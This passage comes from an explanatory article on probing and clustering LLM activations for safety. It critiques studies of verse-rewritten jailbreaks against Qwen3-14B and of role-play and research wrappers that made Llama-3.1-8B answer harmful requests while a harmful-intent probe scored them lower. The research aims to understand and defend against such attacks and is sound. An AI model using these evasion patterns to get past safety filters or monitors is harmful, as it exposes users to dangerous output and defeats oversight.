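To compare a clustering with a set of labels, researchers count pairs of prompts. The Rand index is the share of pairs that the two groupings treat alike, by placing both prompts together or by keeping them apart. The 600 prompts make 179,700 pairs, and the format clusters agree with the outcome labels on 89,700 of them, or 49.9%. This may look like partial agreement, but unrelated groupings of these sizes agree on about half of all pairs by chance. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) corrects for that:

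ARI = (Rand index − expected Rand index) / (1 − expected Rand index).

The adjusted Rand index (ARI) is 1 for identical groupings, averages 0 for random groupings of the same sizes, and can be slightly negative. The two clusters in the example have an ARI of 1 with prompt format and −0.002 with safety outcome.

The number of clusters affects this score. If the researcher set *k* to four, *k*-means would recover the four clouds almost perfectly and so separate the outcomes. But the ARI with outcome still could not exceed about 0.5, because every pair of unsafe prompts in different formats would count as a disagreement. A low ARI may therefore mean only that the clusters subdivide the labeled groups.

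The silhouette measures how compact and well separated groups are, and it needs no labels. For one activation, let *a* be its average distance to the other members of its own group and *b* its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. Its silhouette is (*b* − *a*) divided by the larger of the two, which gives a value from −1 to 1. Researchers average this value over all activations. In the example, the format groups score about 0.7. Grouping the activations by outcome label instead gives a score of only about 0.2, even though a straight line separates the outcomes with few errors. Noise in other dimensions also lowers the score. If each activation had 4,096 dimensions, and the other 4,094 contained only independent noise of the same size, the format groups would score below 0.01 even though their means were just as far apart.

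### Why a two-dimensional plot is not a test

Researchers often present clusters as a scatter plot, which shows only two of the thousands of dimensions. A PCA plot keeps the two directions of greatest variance. Suppose the example also had an axis for prompt length, with means at plus and minus 4. The plot would show format (variance 26) and length (variance 17) but leave out outcome (variance 5). Safe and unsafe answers would overlap completely in the plot, even though a probe could still predict the outcome with 97.7% accuracy.

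UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) links each activation to a small number of nearest neighbours, then places the points on a plane so that linked points lie close together and others lie further apart. This can reveal groups that no linear projection onto a plane would show. But the links are local, so the sizes of the groups and the distances between them mean little. Changing the number of neighbours or the random seed can also change the layout, and a small number of neighbours may split one continuous cloud of points into separate groups.

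A clear gap between clusters in a plot doesn't provide an error rate for new prompts, and a researcher who looks at 40 layers can publish the one with the cleanest gap. Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, left out such plots because standard techniques often distort high-dimensional geometry. Sorokoletova and colleagues found that their projection separated verse from prose better than safe from unsafe, and they also fitted probes. Plots can help researchers decide what to test, but the test requires labels and held-out data.

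### Taking format out first

A researcher who suspects that format is hiding another property can cluster each format separately. Among the verse prompts, the variance is 1 along the format axis and 5 along the outcome axis, so the first component now lies along the outcome axis. Two-cluster *k*-means splits the prompts near zero on that axis. About 97.7% of them land in the group that matches their outcome, which gives an ARI of about 0.91. Subtracting each format's mean from its activations has the same effect and keeps all 600 prompts in one analysis.

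Subtraction works this well only because the two properties are unrelated in the example. Suppose that 80% of the verse prompts and 20% of the prose prompts led to unsafe answers. The mean on the outcome axis is then +1.2 for verse and −1.2 for prose, so subtracting these means also removes part of the outcome difference. Unsafe verse moves from +2 to +0.8, and unsafe prose moves from +2 to +3.2. Splitting the combined prompts at zero then matches the outcome for only 83% of them. Clustering each format separately would still match about 97%, but the researcher would need some labels to tell which verse cluster corresponds to which prose cluster.

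Both corrections require the researcher to know the format of every prompt. A confound that she has not thought of stays in the data.

### When a distractor displaces knowledge

Real activations lack the known axes of the worked example, so researchers have inserted a distracting property into real prompts and checked whether unsupervised methods, which use no labels, detected that property. These experiments mainly tested contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* as a way to find what a model knows.

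CCS starts with yes-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" and answers each one both ways, which produces a pair of texts, *x*<sup>+</sup> ending in "Yes" and *x*<sup>−</sup> ending in "No". The activations of the two texts differ because of the last word, and Burns and colleagues did not want the probe to detect that. They therefore subtracted the mean of all "Yes" activations from the "Yes" group and did the same for "No", just as the researcher above subtracted format means. They then trained a linear probe *p* to minimise, over all pairs,

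[*p*(*x*<sup>+</sup>) − (1 − *p*(*x*<sup>−</sup>))]² + min{*p*(*x*<sup>+</sup>), *p*(*x*<sup>−</sup>)}².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term rules out the uninformative solution in which both probabilities are 0.5. Training uses no labels, so the probe divides the questions into two groups without determining which group means "yes". Burns and colleagues calculated the accuracy for both possible assignments and reported the higher one.

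CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for logistic regression trained with labels. For UnifiedQA, adding a prefix of wrongly answered questions cut the accuracy of the model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. Burns and colleagues argued that CCS finds truth because few other properties in a language model are likely to be consistent in this way.

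Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) disproved that argument in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. A probe could track any yes-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, by giving *x*<sup>+</sup> a 1 and *x*<sup>−</sup> a 0 when the question has the property, and the reverse when it does not. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero. As Farquhar and colleagues note, this proves only that such a probe exists. A linear probe may be unable to express it, and training may not find it.

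Their experiments tested what training finds in practice. They asked Chinchilla-70B, a language model, whether film reviews from the IMDb dataset were positive or negative, and recorded its activations at layer 30 of 80. They then modified the prompts by adding the word "Banana" to the end of a random half and "Shed" to the rest. On the original prompts, CCS, *k*-means and PCA all recovered the sentiment well. On the modified prompts, their accuracy for sentiment fell to chance, 50%. PCA and *k*-means instead separated Banana from Shed, as did many of the CCS probes, some of them perfectly. Logistic regression with labels worked well in all the experiments, so the sentiment could still be read from the activations.

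A second version replaced the odd words with a sentence saying that a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random. The unsupervised methods then predicted Alice's opinion. Farquhar and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation is that the methods detected only whether two words matched, since each prompt contained "positive" or "negative" once as Alice's view and once as the proposed answer. Predicting her opinion therefore doesn't show that the methods found the model's representation of her belief.

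The effect weakened in another experiment with a less explicit distractor, where the prompt only explained that Alice always gave wrong answers about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes matched her answers, but PCA and *k*-means still mostly identified the true topic.

A distracting word can affect a method that compares the two members of a pair, even though both contain it. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*. If the model also encodes combinations, such as "positive" followed by "Banana", then the typical difference between the two members varies between Banana prompts and Shed prompts. Subtracting one average difference from all pairs leaves a remainder that points one way for Banana and the opposite way for Shed, so the word creates a strong contrast of its own.

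Their remedy combines clustering with subtracting group means. They average the two activations in each pair, which should cancel the contrast between true and false, and cluster the averages. Within each cluster, they normalise the positive and negative members separately, then fit CCS or take the top principal component of the pair differences. They don't have to name the distractor in advance. The table gives accuracies for sentiment on prompts with a distractor, at layer 24 of Mistral-7B.

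| Method | Random word: usual normalisation | Random word: by cluster | Alice's opinion: usual normalisation | Alice's opinion: by cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| Top principal component | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Logistic regression with labels | 0.94 | – | 0.85 | – |

Removing the distractor recovered much of the lost accuracy in three of the four comparisons, though none of the unsupervised results matched the supervised one. Laurito and colleagues' results support the general warning about distraction, but they found a weaker effect than Farquhar and colleagues had. Only a few of their CCS probes for Mistral-7B tracked Alice's opinion, and they could not reproduce the result about companies on three other models.

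### Safe and harmful statements

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) applied CCS to safety in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*. They wrote pairs of statements, one expressing a harmful stereotype or belief and the other its safe counterpart, and made two versions of each statement, one with "Yes" added and one with "No". CCS therefore gives four scores for each pair. If the probe has found a coherent distinction, these scores should be related, so that a high score for the safe statement with "Yes" goes with a high score for the harmful statement with "No".

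Their contradiction index measures failures of this pattern:

*p*(safe, Yes) × *p*(harmful, Yes) + *p*(safe, No) × *p*(harmful, No).

If the probe scores "Yes" at 0.92 for the safe statement and 0.14 for the harmful one, with "No" getting the remainder each time, the index is 0.20. Scores of 0.85 and 0.88 give 0.77, because the probe gives high scores to two opposed claims. A second measure, polar consistency, compares the scores that ought to match and becomes negative when the preference for one statement reverses between "Yes" and "No". It is close to zero for a coherent probe but also zero for a probe that scores every text at 0.5, so researchers have to read it alongside accuracy.

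Sadiekh and colleagues tested 16 models with between 110 million and 9 billion parameters. In models with at least 2 billion, 28% of layers separated safe from harmful statements without labels at an accuracy of 0.75 or more, compared with 1.6% in smaller models.

One of the datasets used by Sadiekh and colleagues contains only pairs that differ by negation. It controls well for the word "not", which appears in 52.8% of the harmful statements and 47.5% of the safe ones, so a rule based on that word alone would be right about 53% of the time. When they replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt" as a control, both measures changed markedly. In the larger models, polar consistency changed by 0.274 on average and the contradiction index by 0.322. Sadiekh and colleagues take this as evidence that the probes respond to meaning and not to sentence structure.

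The control shows that the negation matters, but not that harmfulness is the property the probe tracks. Safe statements such as "Women are effective leaders in many fields" also tend to be true and socially approved, so a CCS probe that tracked truth or social approval would pass the same tests. The comparison also includes only models and layers with an accuracy of at least 0.625, which selects the cases where CCS worked. Because the labels describe statements, they do not show whether a user's request is harmful or whether a model will answer it safely.

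### Harmful and harmless prompts in separate groups

Other researchers have looked at requests directly and reported that harmful and harmless ones occupy different regions. In an early and influential paper, *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) asked why a safety prompt (an instruction to behave safely, placed before the user's text) makes a model refuse more often. The prompt might help the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones, or just make it more likely to refuse overall.

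"On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models" compares the activations of harmful and harmless questions in eight chat models of about 7 billion parameters. GPT-3.5 wrote pairs of "How to" questions around the same verb, such as disposing of evidence after a crime and disposing of recyclable materials. The final set had 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions, with average lengths of 14.0 and 13.8 tokens. The paper tests each model with no safety prompt and with each of three safety prompts, and applies PCA to the last input token's activation at the top layer. The harmful and harmless questions were largely separate in the first two components even without a safety prompt. Adding one did not noticeably widen the gap, but it moved both groups in a similar direction, towards more refusal. With its developer's default safety prompt, llama-2-chat refused 21% of the harmless questions,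 up from 4% without a safety prompt.

Because of the matching in this study, the groups differ little in format and length, and all the questions come from the same source. This is equivalent to clustering within one format, and it helps explain why harmfulness appears in the leading components. The groups still differ in vocabulary and topic, with crime and captivity in one and cameras and recycling in the other. Zheng and colleagues also discarded pairs whose harmless question GPT-3.5 refused, which removed some ambiguous cases and probably widened the gap. They drew the boundary with logistic regression, using the harmfulness labels, although the picture looks like a clustering.

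Saglam and colleagues extended the comparison to more than 260,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a dataset of direct prompts, which make a request plainly, and adversarial prompts, which wrap it in a story or another jailbreak tactic. Each kind includes harmful and benign prompts. At the final layer of the chat models they tested, direct harmful and direct benign prompts formed well-separated groups, and both lay apart from the adversarial prompts. The harmful and benign adversarial prompts overlapped. They summarise this in a conceptual drawing, with positions based on Wasserstein distances, which measure how far one cloud of points would have to move to match another.

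Direct and adversarial prompts differ mainly in format. Direct prompts average 15 tokens if benign and 19 if harmful, while adversarial ones average 155 and 186. In another of the study's experiments, adding just one sentence of about 15 tokens that asked for step-by-step reasoning made activations for the two versions of the same questions linearly separable in later layers.

The separation within the direct prompts is better evidence about harm, because GPT-4 wrote the benign ones to resemble unsafe requests in their keywords or topics. But it wrote the harmful ones from different instructions, based on 13 risk categories, so the groups may differ in style as well as intent. Where the adversarial prompts overlap, the activations may still contain information about harm. A six-layer neural network trained on the final-layer activations of Llama 3.1-8B Instruct distinguished harmful from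 benign prompts with an AUROC of 0.981 on the WildJailbreak test set, which includes both direct and adversarial prompts. That classifier may have used intent, traces of how the prompts were produced, or both. Saglam and colleagues acknowledge that this part of their work depends on a single dataset.

### Centres, neighbours and boundaries

Distances can also be combined with labels to test which part of the geometry carries the information. *Geometry-Lite* (Sim and Park, 2026) compares three readouts. The centroid readout compares a new prompt's distances to the mean activation of the safe prompts and the mean activation of the unsafe prompts. The neighbourhood readout compares the new prompt's average distance to the eight nearest training prompts in each class. The linear readout is a logistic regression. Sim and Park computed each score at every layer from the last prompt token, summarised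 the scores across layers, and trained a final classifier on the summaries.

Like *k*-means, the centroid readout assigns each activation to the nearest centre, but it gets its centres from labels. In the balanced example, the means of the unsafe and safe prompts are both at 0 on the format axis, but at +2 and −2 respectively on the outcome axis. Format cancels out, and the nearest-centre rule is right 97.7% of the time. *K*-means failed to separate the prompts by outcome in this example because it placed its centres elsewhere.

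Sim and Park used nine models and seven safety benchmarks whose labels mark whether a prompt is unsafe, which corresponds to harmful intent here. They tested the readouts on new prompts from the same benchmarks, then on a benchmark left out of training. The table gives average AUROCs, and its last column covers the three benchmarks they had designated as hard.

| Readout | Same benchmarks | Left-out benchmark, all seven | Left-out benchmark, three hard ones |
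|---|---|---|---|
| Centroid | 0.883 | 0.874 | 0.837 |
| Neighbourhood | 0.942 | 0.874 | 0.789 |
| Linear boundary | 0.950 | 0.882 | 0.825 |
| All three | 0.955 | 0.898 | 0.821 |

The centroid readout is clearly the weakest on familiar benchmarks but slightly ahead on the hard left-out ones. Sim and Park also measured the gap between the class averages relative to the spread within each class. From the training benchmarks to the hard left-out ones, this ratio fell from 2.80 to 0.85 for the linear boundary, but only from 1.05 to 0.96 for the centroid readout. Much of the linear boundary's advantage was therefore specific to the mixture of benchmarks they trained it on, as one would expect if it had partly learned to recognise the datasets.

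Class means can still be confounded. In the version of the example where 80% of verse prompts and 20% of prose prompts drew unsafe answers, the unsafe mean lies at +3 on the format axis and the safe mean at −3, a larger difference than the one on the outcome axis. Almost every verse prompt is therefore closer to the unsafe mean, and almost every prose prompt is closer to the safe one. Assigning each prompt to the nearer mean would give the right outcome about 80% of the time, but only by separating verse from prose. A logistic regression on the same activations could still predict the outcome almost perfectly.

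## What did the study of verse and prose prompts find?

A chat model that refuses a plainly worded harmful request will sometimes answer the same request when it is written as a poem. In *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, Sorokoletova and colleagues asked whether the cause is a particular poetic device, a failure to recognise verse, or a broader change in how the model processes unusual text. Using the model's attention weights, they could easily tell verse from prose but had difficulty telling safe answers from unsafe ones.

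### The prompts and the answers

The requests came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark published by the consortium MLCommons. The language model DeepSeek-R1 rewrote them as poems. Sorokoletova and colleagues gave both versions to Qwen3-14B with its step-by-step "thinking" mode switched off. A group of language models judged whether each answer was safe, and people verified the labels.

| Format | Safe answers | Unsafe answers | Total | Share unsafe |
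|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 1,072 | 125 | 1,197 | 10.44% |
| Verse | 637 | 563 | 1,200 | 46.92% |
| Both | 1,709 | 688 | 2,397 | 28.70% |

Since the two sets contain essentially the same requests, the rewriting must account for nearly all of the increase. But rewriting a prompt changes its rhyme, vocabulary, length and explicitness together, so the researchers also altered poems piece by piece to separate these effects. In the appendix's examples, which are all variants of one prompt, adding or removing purely figurative language did not change whether the answer was safe, and neither did removing technical terms. The researchers concluded that no single device is responsible. They think a successful poem combines an unusual style with softer, often metaphorical words in place of the explicit harmful ones.

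### From millions of attention weights to 72 numbers

Sorokoletova and colleagues used the first 50 tokens of the answer. For a 200-token prompt, Qwen3-14B's 1,600 attention heads assign 16 million weights to the prompt alone over those 50 tokens. They reduced the weights to 72 numbers by grouping them in several ways.

The researchers first sorted the prompt's tokens into six categories. Language models acting as judges marked the figurative passages, the passages that stated the harmful request, and the technical terms. Text that was neither figurative nor part of the harmful request counted as "setup". The other two categories were function words, such as articles and prepositions, and punctuation, which included line breaks. A token could belong to several categories, so a metaphor that expressed the harmful request counted as both figurative and harmful.

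Next they grouped the layers by applying Ward's method to the correlations between the layers' attention profiles, measured on 40 separate prompts. The four groups were layer 0, layers 1 to 4, layers 5 and 6, and layers 7 to 39. They also divided the generated tokens into three phases. Where several heads attended to the same position, they kept only the largest weight.

Averaging attention within each combination of 3 phases, 4 layer groups and 6 categories gives 72 numbers per prompt. One is the average attention to punctuation in layers 5 and 6 at the start of the answer.

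### The probes and the projection

Sorokoletova and colleagues trained three probes, each a logistic regression with an L1 penalty. One predicted format from all the prompts, and the other two predicted safety, one within prose and one within verse. For the format probe, they kept the two versions of a request in the same fold. Unsafe answers were rare in prose, so for the prose safety probe they drew five random samples of 122 safe answers and compared each with 122 unsafe ones.

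They repeated the task with two classifiers that can draw curved boundaries, a small neural network and a support vector classifier. The paper gives no AUROC for the neural network.

| Property predicted | Logistic regression: accuracy | Logistic regression: AUROC | Neural network: accuracy | Support vector classifier: accuracy | Support vector classifier: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format, all prompts | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 1.000 |
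| Safety, prose only | 0.673 | 0.709 | 0.638 | 0.601 | 0.652 |
| Safety, verse only | 0.658 | 0.722 | 0.671 | 0.654 | 0.717 |

The format probe was almost perfect and used only 39 of the 72 numbers. The safety probes were much less accurate but still informative. Guessing would be right 50% of the time on the balanced prose samples, and always predicting "safe" would be right 53.1% of the time on verse. Sorokoletova and colleagues describe the safety signal as a systematic but weak trace.

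They took the similar scores of the non-linear classifiers as confirmation that a linear probe can detect the relevant signal. That is reasonable for verse, where each training fold had 960 prompts and no classifier did noticeably better than another. For prose, both non-linear classifiers did worse than the linear one, but each training fold had only about 195 prompts, so the result is weak evidence about whether a curved boundary exists.

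The paper's other evidence is a plot of the first three principal components, which account for 79.4% of the variance in the 72 numbers. Safe and unsafe answers overlap heavily in the plot. Verse prompts form a compact group, while prose prompts spread over a much larger region that partly covers the verse group. The abstract describes this as clustering that clearly separates the formats, but neither the results section nor the appendix gives a numerical clustering score, such as an adjusted Rand index or a silhouette. The appendix names clustering algorithms, but the paper used them to group layers and topics. The probes are better evidence on both questions, particularly safety, because a property that accounts for little of the variance can be missing from the leading components and still be decodable.

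### Why safety needs a separate probe in each format

If the researchers had trained one safety probe on all 2,397 prompts, they could not have interpreted its score, because the detector described earlier, which gives every poem a 1 and every prose prompt a 0, would also have scored well. The paper does not calculate that detector's score, but it gives the counts needed to do so.

Of the 688 unsafe answers, 563 were responses to verse (81.8%). Of the 1,709 safe answers, 637 were (37.3%). There are 688 × 1,709 = 1,175,792 pairs of one unsafe and one safe answer, and the detector treats them as follows:

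| Unsafe answer to | Safe answer to | Pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verse | Prose | 603,536 (51.3%) | Correct order |
| Verse | Verse | 358,631 (30.5%) | Tie |
| Prose | Prose | 134,000 (11.4%) | Tie |
| Prose | Verse | 79,625 (6.8%) | Wrong order |

The AUROC is therefore 0.513 + 0.419/2, or about 0.72, close to what the real safety probes achieved within each format (0.709 and 0.722).

A pooled probe that used both kinds of information would score even higher. If it ranked every poem above every prose prompt and ordered the prompts within each format as well as the real probes did, its AUROC would be about 0.81, with most of the improvement over chance coming from format. A reader who saw only that score might reasonably conclude that attention carries a fairly strong safety signal.

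Within one format, the verse detector gives every prompt the same score, so its AUROC falls to 0.5. The separate safety probes must therefore have relied on something other than the difference between verse and prose, but it could have been another property that varies within a format, such as topic. For example, if Qwen3-14B refuses requests about weapons more reliably than requests for specialised advice, a probe that detected topic would predict the outcome fairly well in both formats.

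### What else could separate verse from prose

The near-perfect format score may have a simple explanation that the paper does not test. The verse prompts were about 3.3 times as long as the prose prompts, and attention weights depend on length. A head computes a score *s* for each of the *n* tokens it can attend to and converts the scores to weights with the softmax function:

weight on token *i* = e<sup>*s<sub>i</sub>*</sup> / (e<sup>*s*<sub>1</sub></sup> + e<sup>*s*<sub>2</sub></sup> + … + e<sup>*s<sub>n</sub>*</sup>).

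Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, points out that each additional token enlarges the denominator, while the numerator for a given token stays the same. The weights therefore become smaller and flatter as the text grows. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes this as more positions sharing a budget of one.

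If a head gives half its weight to the prompt, the average weight per token is 0.0083 in a prose prompt of 60 tokens and 0.0025 in a poem of 200 tokens. A probe could tell the two apart from this average alone, even if the head gave every prompt token the same weight. Keeping the largest weight among the heads raises both averages, but each head's weights still add up to the same fixed total.

How accurately prompts could be classified by length alone depends on how much length varies within each format. If about two-thirds of the prompts in each format were within a factor of 1.5 of that format's typical length, and the logarithms of the lengths followed a bell curve, the best cut-off on length would classify about 93% of prompts correctly. With a factor of 1.3, it would classify about 98 or 99% correctly, which is roughly the format probe's accuracy.

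Length would also help explain the shape of the projection. When a fixed share of attention is divided among *n* tokens, the average falls steeply at first and then levels off. Doubling a prompt from 30 to 60 tokens lowers the average in the example by 0.0083, but doubling it from 100 to 200 lowers it by only 0.0025. The short prose prompts would therefore spread out and the longer verse prompts would bunch together, as they did. Alternatively, the poems may have bunched together because they resemble one another, since DeepSeek-R1 wrote them all from a small set of examples. In that case the probe may partly detect DeepSeek-R1's style and might do worse on poems by other writers.

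Luo and colleagues measured this dilution directly in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When they added wrappers to requests, total attention to a fixed block of 13 tokens in the system prompt fell from 0.383 to 0.225. Their main result held when they repeated the analysis after dividing by that total. A classifier they trained on prompt length alone reached AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.62, too low to explain their scores. Sorokoletova and colleagues report neither check in their results or appendix.

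A length baseline is easy to run, and researchers can easily add others. *Represented but misread* (2026), which tests whether activations carry information about a text's authorship, compares its probes with classifiers trained on 14 surface statistics, including text length and punctuation. It also uses classifiers trained on short sequences of characters or words, and a probe on the average input embedding, before the network processes it. Similar baselines here would show how much of the format score requires the model.

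The token categories are another possible source of the format score, because judges assigned them by reading the prompts. Figurative language is common in poems and rare in plain requests. If a prose prompt contains no figurative passage, the procedure has no attention to average for that category, and the probe can use whatever value is filled in as a sign of prose. A poem's line breaks also change what the punctuation category contains. The 72 numbers therefore mix information from Qwen3-14B's attention with information from the annotation. One could measure the annotation's contribution by replacing every attention weight with an equal share and refitting the probe. Any remaining accuracy would come from length and categories.

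The probe's weights fit this account fairly well. Attention to punctuation was by far the strongest sign of prose, followed by attention to function words. Dilution would produce this pattern, since the average token receives more attention in a short prompt. Attention to figurative language pointed towards verse. Length alone does not predict this, but the categories might. The weights are hard to compare because they come from a second fit on unstandardised features with an L2 penalty. A feature with a large weight may vary so little between prompts that it hardly affects the prediction.

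The 72 numbers still distinguish these poems from these prose prompts. In this dataset, length, line breaks and metaphor are all part of the difference in form. The baselines matter for the further claim that the model recognises poetry, because any text three times as long, with line breaks throughout, would probably change the attention pattern in much the same way.

### How much the weak safety scores can show

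The prose safety score is imprecise. Each balanced sample had 244 prompts, so a test fold held about 49. With an accuracy of 0.673, the standard error for one fold is √(0.673 × 0.327 / 49), or about 0.07. Sorokoletova and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.087 across 25 test folds. Averaging over the folds reduces the error, but by less than averaging over 25 independent folds would, because all five samples draw on nearly the same small set of unsafe answers.

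Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, says researchers often underestimate such errors. He puts the error of cross-validated accuracy at about ±10 percentage points for 100 samples and finds that the standard error across folds strongly understates it. If the error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, 244 prompts give about ±6 points. The prose accuracy could then be between about 0.61 and 0.74, which is clearly above chance but too wide a range to show whether safety is easier to read in prose or in verse.

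The comparison with format is also uneven. The format probe had more than 1,900 prompts in each training fold, about ten times as many as the prose safety probe. Its labels were certain, since the researchers knew which prompts were poems, while the safety labels depend on judges and on a single answer to each prompt. If one safety label in ten were wrong at random, a probe with a true accuracy of 0.70 would appear to have 0.66. Noise of that size would not close the gap in accuracy, and neither would a few more prompts, since the verse safety probe had 960 training prompts and did no better. Format is almost certainly easier to read from these 72 numbers than safety is.

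The safety signal could be weak in the model or only in the summary, and the timing of the measurements suggests that the summary lost much of it. The researchers recorded attention while the model was already writing its answer. A refusal is usually clear from the first sentence, so by the fiftieth token the text often shows whether the model has refused. The model uses that text to choose its next words, so its activations at that stage almost certainly distinguish a refusal from a set of instructions. The 72 numbers leave out most of this because they measure attention to the prompt and not to the answer so far.

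The averaging discards more information because layers 7 to 39, 33 of the model's 40 layers, share one set of 18 numbers. If three heads in layer 20 responded differently to prompts that the model was about to refuse, their effect could disappear in the average. Finer measurements can do much better in at least one other setting. A classifier that Luo and colleagues trained on outcomes, using attention from individual heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, reached an AUROC of 0.930 on harmful requests in wrappers. The model, prompts and features all differ, so we can't infer from this figure how well a classifier using Qwen3-14B's individual heads would perform.

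Sorokoletova and colleagues interpret the weak scores as a sign that safety-relevant computation is not concentrated in attention and probably involves later components, such as the feed-forward blocks and the residual stream. They may be right, but the scores could also be weak because the averaging removed a signal that was present in the attention heads.

### The explanation and its evidence

Sorokoletova and colleagues offer an explanation that goes beyond these scores. They argue that poems succeed because many small irregularities of style put the model into a different pattern of processing, which is largely independent of its detection of harmful content, and because the poems avoid the words that safety training taught it to react to. They reject the explanation that the model fails to recognise the poems as poems.

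The first part depends on what "recognise" means. The format probe shows that a trained classifier can sort the prompts by format, but not that the model uses any category of "poem" when it answers. According to the abstract, models distinguish the formats accurately "yet struggle to predict jailbreak success", but the probes did both tasks.

The claim about harm detection has less support because every prompt in the experiment made a harmful request. No probe could therefore test whether the model's attention distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, in verse or in prose. The safety labels record only the outcome, and a model could detect the harm in a poem and answer it anyway.

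The main argument for independence is that the format and safety probes gave weight to largely different numbers. But an L1 penalty keeps some of several correlated numbers and drops the rest, so two probes can select different numbers even when they draw on related signals. The design also makes different selections more likely, because each safety probe was trained on only one format, and a number that separates poems from prose may vary little among poems.

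Some results in the appendix conflict with this interpretation. In both formats, attention to the harmful request was the most important category for predicting safety, which is hard to reconcile with a process that has little to do with harmful content. Several other categories changed roles between formats. Attention to figurative language and to technical terms predicted a safe answer in verse and an unsafe one in prose. The prose probe is noisy, so these reversals may be due to chance. If they are real, the relation between attention and safety depends on format, and format and safety are not independent.

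The study's strongest evidence that form affects safety is the increase in unsafe answers from about 10% to 47%, which does not depend on any probe. Probes on this attention summary separate the two forms almost perfectly but predict only modestly which poems will succeed. Both findings are compatible with the proposed explanation, but also with a simpler one, in which the poems express the request less explicitly and the model sometimes fails to detect that it is harmful.

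Sorokoletova and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Averaging hides local peaks in attention, and keeping only the strongest head may conceal specialised ones. They did not test how the results depend on the choice of token categories, or examine the feed-forward blocks or the residual stream. They studied one model with a fixed answer length and did not check whether the findings hold for other models, although they think this is likely because similar poems work against those models. They propose looking next for a direction in activation space that corresponds to a "poetic processing mode" and weakening it while the model reads a harmful poem. If the model then refused more often, that would be direct evidence that the poetic form changes its behaviour through that direction.

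## Can a probe for harmful intent tell whether the model will comply?

Developers can use a probe for harmful intent as a filter that blocks prompts scoring above a threshold before the model answers them. Researchers usually validate such a filter by checking how well it separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. But the operator of a chat service mainly wants to stop the harmful requests that the model would answer. These may be a small share of all harmful requests, so a filter could recognise most harmful requests and still miss nearly all of the ones the model would answer.

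Sorokoletova and colleagues could not test for this because all their prompts contained harmful requests. Luo and colleagues gave a model both harmful and harmless requests, each with and without a wrapper, and recorded its answers.

### Harmful and harmless requests, plain and wrapped

The requests, 100 harmful and 100 harmless, came from JailbreakBench, a public test set. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct received each request twice, once plain and once inside one of five fixed wrappers, for a total of 400 prompts. The wrappers supplied pretexts such as a role-play or a research study. Each wrapper appeared with 20 harmful and 20 harmless requests, so recognising the wrapper would not help a classifier identify intent. Llama Guard 3, a model built to classify text as safe or unsafe, judged the answers, and Qwen3-14B judged them again with a stricter rubric.

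Luo and colleagues tested a score that comes from an ensemble of decision trees rather than a linear probe, although people would use it for the same purpose. They inserted three trained vectors into the system prompt and measured how much each of 20 attention heads attended to them from the last position of the input. The ensemble, trained on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 safe prompts from another dataset, BeaverTails, turned these measurements into a score between 0 and 1. The vectors always sit in the same place, so a wrapper cannot change which tokens the score depends on. The model's answers came from separate runs without the vectors.

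To describe how the score responds to intent and to wrapping, let *μ<sub>hw</sub>* be the average score of one group of prompts, where *h* is 1 for harmful requests and *w* is 1 for wrapped ones. The effect of harmful intent is the difference between harmful and harmless requests, averaged over plain and wrapped prompts:

*τ<sub>H</sub>* = ½[(*μ*<sub>10</sub> − *μ*<sub>00</sub>) + (*μ*<sub>11</sub> − *μ*<sub>01</sub>)].

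The effect of wrapping is the difference between wrapped and plain prompts, averaged over harmless and harmful requests:

*τ<sub>W</sub>* = ½[(*μ*<sub>01</sub> − *μ*<sub>00</sub>) + (*μ*<sub>11</sub> − *μ*<sub>10</sub>)].

The interaction is the effect of wrapping on harmful requests minus its effect on harmless ones:

*τ<sub>HW</sub>* = (*μ*<sub>11</sub> − *μ*<sub>10</sub>) − (*μ*<sub>01</sub> − *μ*<sub>00</sub>).

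The estimates were 0.521 for intent, −0.094 for wrapping and −0.257 for the interaction. By these estimates, wrapping raised the average score of harmless requests by about 0.03 and lowered that of harmful requests by about 0.22, so the gap between them shrank from about 0.65 to 0.39. The model also answered more of the harmful requests when they were wrapped.

| | Plain | Wrapped |
|---|---|---|
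| Harmful requests that drew a harmful answer | 5 of 100 | 27 of 100 |
| AUROC for harmful intent | 0.936 | 0.803 |
| AUROC for outcome, harmful requests only | 0.128 | 0.220 |

The wrapped prompts were more dangerous than the plain ones but scored as less harmful. The score still detected harmful intent fairly well, at 0.803, but was worse than chance at predicting which attacks would succeed.

### A reversed ranking

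With an AUROC of 0.220, the score does carry information about the outcome, but it tends to rank failed attacks above successful ones. The estimate is imprecise because it rests on 27 successes, but its 95% interval, 0.109 to 0.343, is entirely below chance (0.5). Three of the five wrappers produced only two successes each, so the other two account for 21 of the 27. Within those two, the AUROC was 0.313, and the interval just reached 0.5. When Luo and colleagues compared each attack with the average for its own wrapper, the AUROC was 0.333, with an interval below 0.5. The reversal therefore probably comes partly from differences between wrappers and partly from differences between requests in the same wrapper.

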